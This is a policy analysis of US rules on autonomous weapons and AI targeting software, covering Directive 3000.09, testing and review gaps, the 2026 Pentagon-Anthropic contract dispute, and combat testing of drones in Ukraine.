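The main American rule on weapon automation is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon can revise itself. The current version, issued in January 2023, covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

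The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person in the loop. It sets out how a weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention can win approval. That is hard to reconcile with a defense official's claim in June 2026, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, described the directive more accurately when he told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

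The directive requires realistic tests of weapons but doesn't give an error rate or a number of trials. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must retest software after changes, watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests, and certify that operators know how to use the weapon. The directive leaves a senior official to develop minimum reliability thresholds, and it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

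Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, as in the 2012 version, or drones, against fast or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
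- weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for supervised defense. If so, it would need the tests but not the senior review, even though this kind of system has the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew. The Army's Patriot manual, quoted by Atherton, allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in the mode where a person makes the decision, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic. This division is reasonable if the computer labels the target correctly, but in 2003 it labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so today's rule would have allowed automatic fire at it.

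The word "intend" in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also matters because, as Just Security notes, some weapons that could act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. A commander needs specific approval to use the autonomous setting, but in the middle of a battle that rule may be the only obstacle.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate testing requirements, so even an urgently needed weapon must formally go through realistic tests. In practice, senior officials use the review before fielding to verify that the testing happened, and a waiver removes that check.

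Outsiders cannot tell how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through them.

### Software that only recommends

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it almost certainly does not cover Maven's yellow boxes and ranked lists. AI inside a weapon has to pass tests, so NOTUS overstates the gap when it writes that the directive leaves out testing for AI in general. The gap concerns programs that propose targets for a person to attack with a separate weapon.

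The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks those the operator has selected. The testing rules apply if a missile launcher's own computer does this, but apparently not if a separate program does it and sends the result to the launcher. This distinction is odd, because the person approving the attack sees much the same thing on the screen in both cases.

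Some rules do apply to such software. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its uses of AI, and the directive reproduces them. One principle is that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. If anyone had applied it strictly to Maven, staff at Central Command might have known whether the software was meant to check the age of records. But the principles don't assign officials to review software or require approval before it is fielded.

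CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee proposed something close to this in its 2027 defense bill, which would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The article also suggests that the directive doesn't currently cover such software.

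The practical objection is that planning software has many functions unrelated to choosing whom to attack, and full weapons testing for every update to a map display would be wasteful. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that nominate or rank targets. Commanders would also learn something useful from 300 careful checks of those functions.

### Faster adoption, fewer checkers

The Pentagon cut its oversight of testing in the year before the Iran war. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that had repeatedly reported the Patriot crews' inadequate training, to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work. The order removed more overseers than testers, because the armed services carry out most of the tests themselves. But the cuts came as more autonomous weapons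 were arriving, and under Directive 3000.09 the office oversees the standards for testing these weapons realistically, judges whether those under its oversight have met them, and sets standards for the data to collect after fielding.

Central Command's civilian-harm team also lost staff. Common Dreams, a progressive news site critical of Hegseth, writes that he has overseen the dismantling of efforts to limit wartime harm to civilians and has spoken of "stupid rules of engagement". The cuts to the team are consistent with that account.

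Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force and told officials to weigh risks as though the country were already at war. It said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The Iran war began seven weeks later, so the preference for speed did not come from the pressure of that war, although the war then gave people less time to question it.

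The strategy's position on risk can't be judged right or wrong in general, because it depends on the task. Slow adoption of software that schedules truck repairs costs money and saves no lives. For software that proposes targets, comparing the risks of slow and fast adoption requires an error rate, and the Pentagon hasn't published one.

In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also directed the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

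The text also requires testing to ensure that AI systems are reliable, calls for a national security test range for AI, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including those the system was not intended for, a quality the Patriot lacked. Whether these provisions slow deployment depends on who has the staff to enforce them.

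The deadline for the new directive was 3 September 2026, but by early December there was no clear sign that the Pentagon had published one. Other changes went ahead. In October Hegseth issued a counter-drone directive, and a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

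Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's memorandum to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from software's targeting recommendations (Gallego, 2026). He also raised the danger that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians so that the host country restricts American bases. Ordinary testing, which measures how often a weapon errs by accident, would miss this danger.

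Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that the military could be trusted to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers do have good reason to want reliable weapons, but the Patriot is a strong counterexample, because its crews never heard what testers had found.

Horowitz wanted Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force. The Senate's defense bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require reports to Congress on incidents and safety tests. The bill takes the phrase about human judgment from the directive but doesn't define it, so an officer who spent 12 minutes on a target and one who spent 20 seconds could both claim to comply.

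### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was using in Maven, had contract terms that barred their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected them, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to security. The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI instead, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

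NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the Pentagon said it did not want to remove human oversight from attacks but would not let a company impose conditions on it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That reads a lot into the decision, because a government can refuse to let a supplier control its weapons without planning to use them in the way the supplier fears.

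The Pentagon makes a good argument about control. An army that depends on a model can't risk the company withdrawing it during a battle, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The June memorandum made this policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on.

The phrase "any lawful use" is a weak standard because Directive 3000.09 is policy, and no general American statute requires a person to approve each attack. A vendor who accepts the phrase relies on rules that the Pentagon can rewrite, and whose senior reviews it can waive. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own principle that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within them, because nobody can test a model for every lawful use. The two sides argued about who should hold the veto, but the veto would have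 mattered less if the Pentagon had published the tests that a language model must pass before it selects targets.

### Saturation, jamming and the fear of being second

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report that calls for closer attention to the dangers of military autonomy, accepts that there is a serious case for delegating decisions to machines. AI processes information faster than any staff can, and a force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy gains an advantage.

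Automatic fire is easiest to justify during a saturation attack. If 30 missiles arrive over two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only 12. The other 18 get through unless the system is allowed to fire by itself, and even a fairly high rate of mistaken shots could kill fewer people than those missiles would. Automatic fire is harder to justify when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the same airspace, as in 2003.

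Jamming creates a different need for automation. A pilot steers a small attack drone over a radio link, and an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link near the target. Onboard software can finish the flight without the link, so the side that allows it will hit more often.

Another concern is that an enemy may delegate decisions to AI first. KTVZ quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, as saying that AI is sharply speeding up the decision cycle for commanders and their staffs. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and included "targeting cycles" among AI's advantages. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy must account for what adversaries are doing.

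This argument is strongest when shooting second may mean being killed, as for a tank, ship or radar under attack. Planners choosing among buildings are seldom in that position. Each side can also fear being second without evidence, and delegate before testing because it expects the other to. Both expectations then prove correct. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, a planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear at two hours per target, but at a few seconds per target the main difference is whether a person or the AI presses the button.

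Autonomy can also give militaries more time to decide whether to fire. Atherton reports that Larry Lewis, the adviser on civilian harm, proposed that commanders accept more risk to unmanned systems. Unlike a Patriot crew that believes a missile is about to hit it, a drone with nobody aboard can wait or fly closer for a better look, and the worst result is a lost drone. Militaries that want autonomy only for faster attacks give up this extra time.

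### Combat as the test in Ukraine

Ukraine has tried out weapon automation in combat rather than on a test range. According to CSIS, software that recognizes targets and helps drones navigate has become routine on the battlefield during the war. CSIS judges that a Russian drone, the V2U, comes closest to full autonomy. More commonly, a pilot picks the target on a video feed, and the software then keeps it in view and flies the last stretch alone, so the attack continues if jamming cuts the link. Under the American directive this would count as semi-autonomous, since a person selected the target.

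Developers in Ukraine learn from real attacks, and in July 2025 the government's defense technology agency, Brave1, began inviting foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. Combat exposes weapons to real jamming and to an enemy that changes methods every few weeks, conditions a test range can't reproduce, so developers find out quickly when a new tactic defeats their software. Combat also provides many trials. If a unit makes 300 attacks in a month and can confirm that none struck a mistaken target, that is good evidence of an error rate below 1 in 100 under that month's conditions.

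It is hard to know whether a drone hit the wrong vehicle. The explosion destroys the drone's camera, and if the link was already down, the pilot never saw the final seconds. Crews can often see from a second drone whether they hit something, but it is harder to see who was inside. Units also have much more reason to record their hits than their errors. Combat data may therefore give a good estimate of the hit rate but a poor one of how often attacks hit the wrong people.

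The results also do not transfer easily to other settings. Few civilians remain within a few kilometers of the front line, so most vehicles there are military and even a mediocre classifier will rarely select a civilian one. In a city, the same software would encounter a much larger share of civilian vehicles. The trials also put people other than the developer at risk. If the true error rate is 5 percent, 300 attacks will include about 15 on the wrong target. A unit that counted carefully and stopped at the first mistake would stop after 20 attacks on average, but stopping is difficult for an army that is short of soldiers and under attack.

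Developers can test targeting software more safely on the same battlefield by running it on video from drones that people are flying. They can record which target it would have chosen and compare that with what the pilot did and what later turned out to be there. This tests the software on a real enemy without letting it kill anyone. It cannot show how the enemy would adapt to a drone that acts alone, but it would catch many of the simpler errors before the software controls an attack. Ukraine has a better excuse than most for skipping this step, because it is fighting off an invasion and every month of testing means more deaths, but a country preparing for a possible war has time for it.

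### The September hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that does not write legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told members a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The hearing came three days before Bloomberg published its account of the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab.

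The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. The Carnegie witness, Steven Feldstein, had earlier criticized how little time operators had to review targets in Iran.

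Their warning follows from the queue arithmetic, at least when there are many targets and few reviewers. A law that requires only human approval sets no minimum time for review. Lawmakers or a commander could instead set the minimum time a proper check takes, and the formula would then give the maximum number of targets a team may approve in a day. For 25 analysts working eight hours each, with a minimum of one hour per target, the limit would be 200.

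Such a cap would need an exception for targets that emerge during the fighting, such as a missile launcher about to drive away. It would also fail if analysts spent the hour looking at the same label. Knowing how long a proper check takes requires data on how often reviewers catch errors after five minutes, an hour or a day. The Pentagon could collect those figures, but the notice lists no witness from the Pentagon or Palantir.
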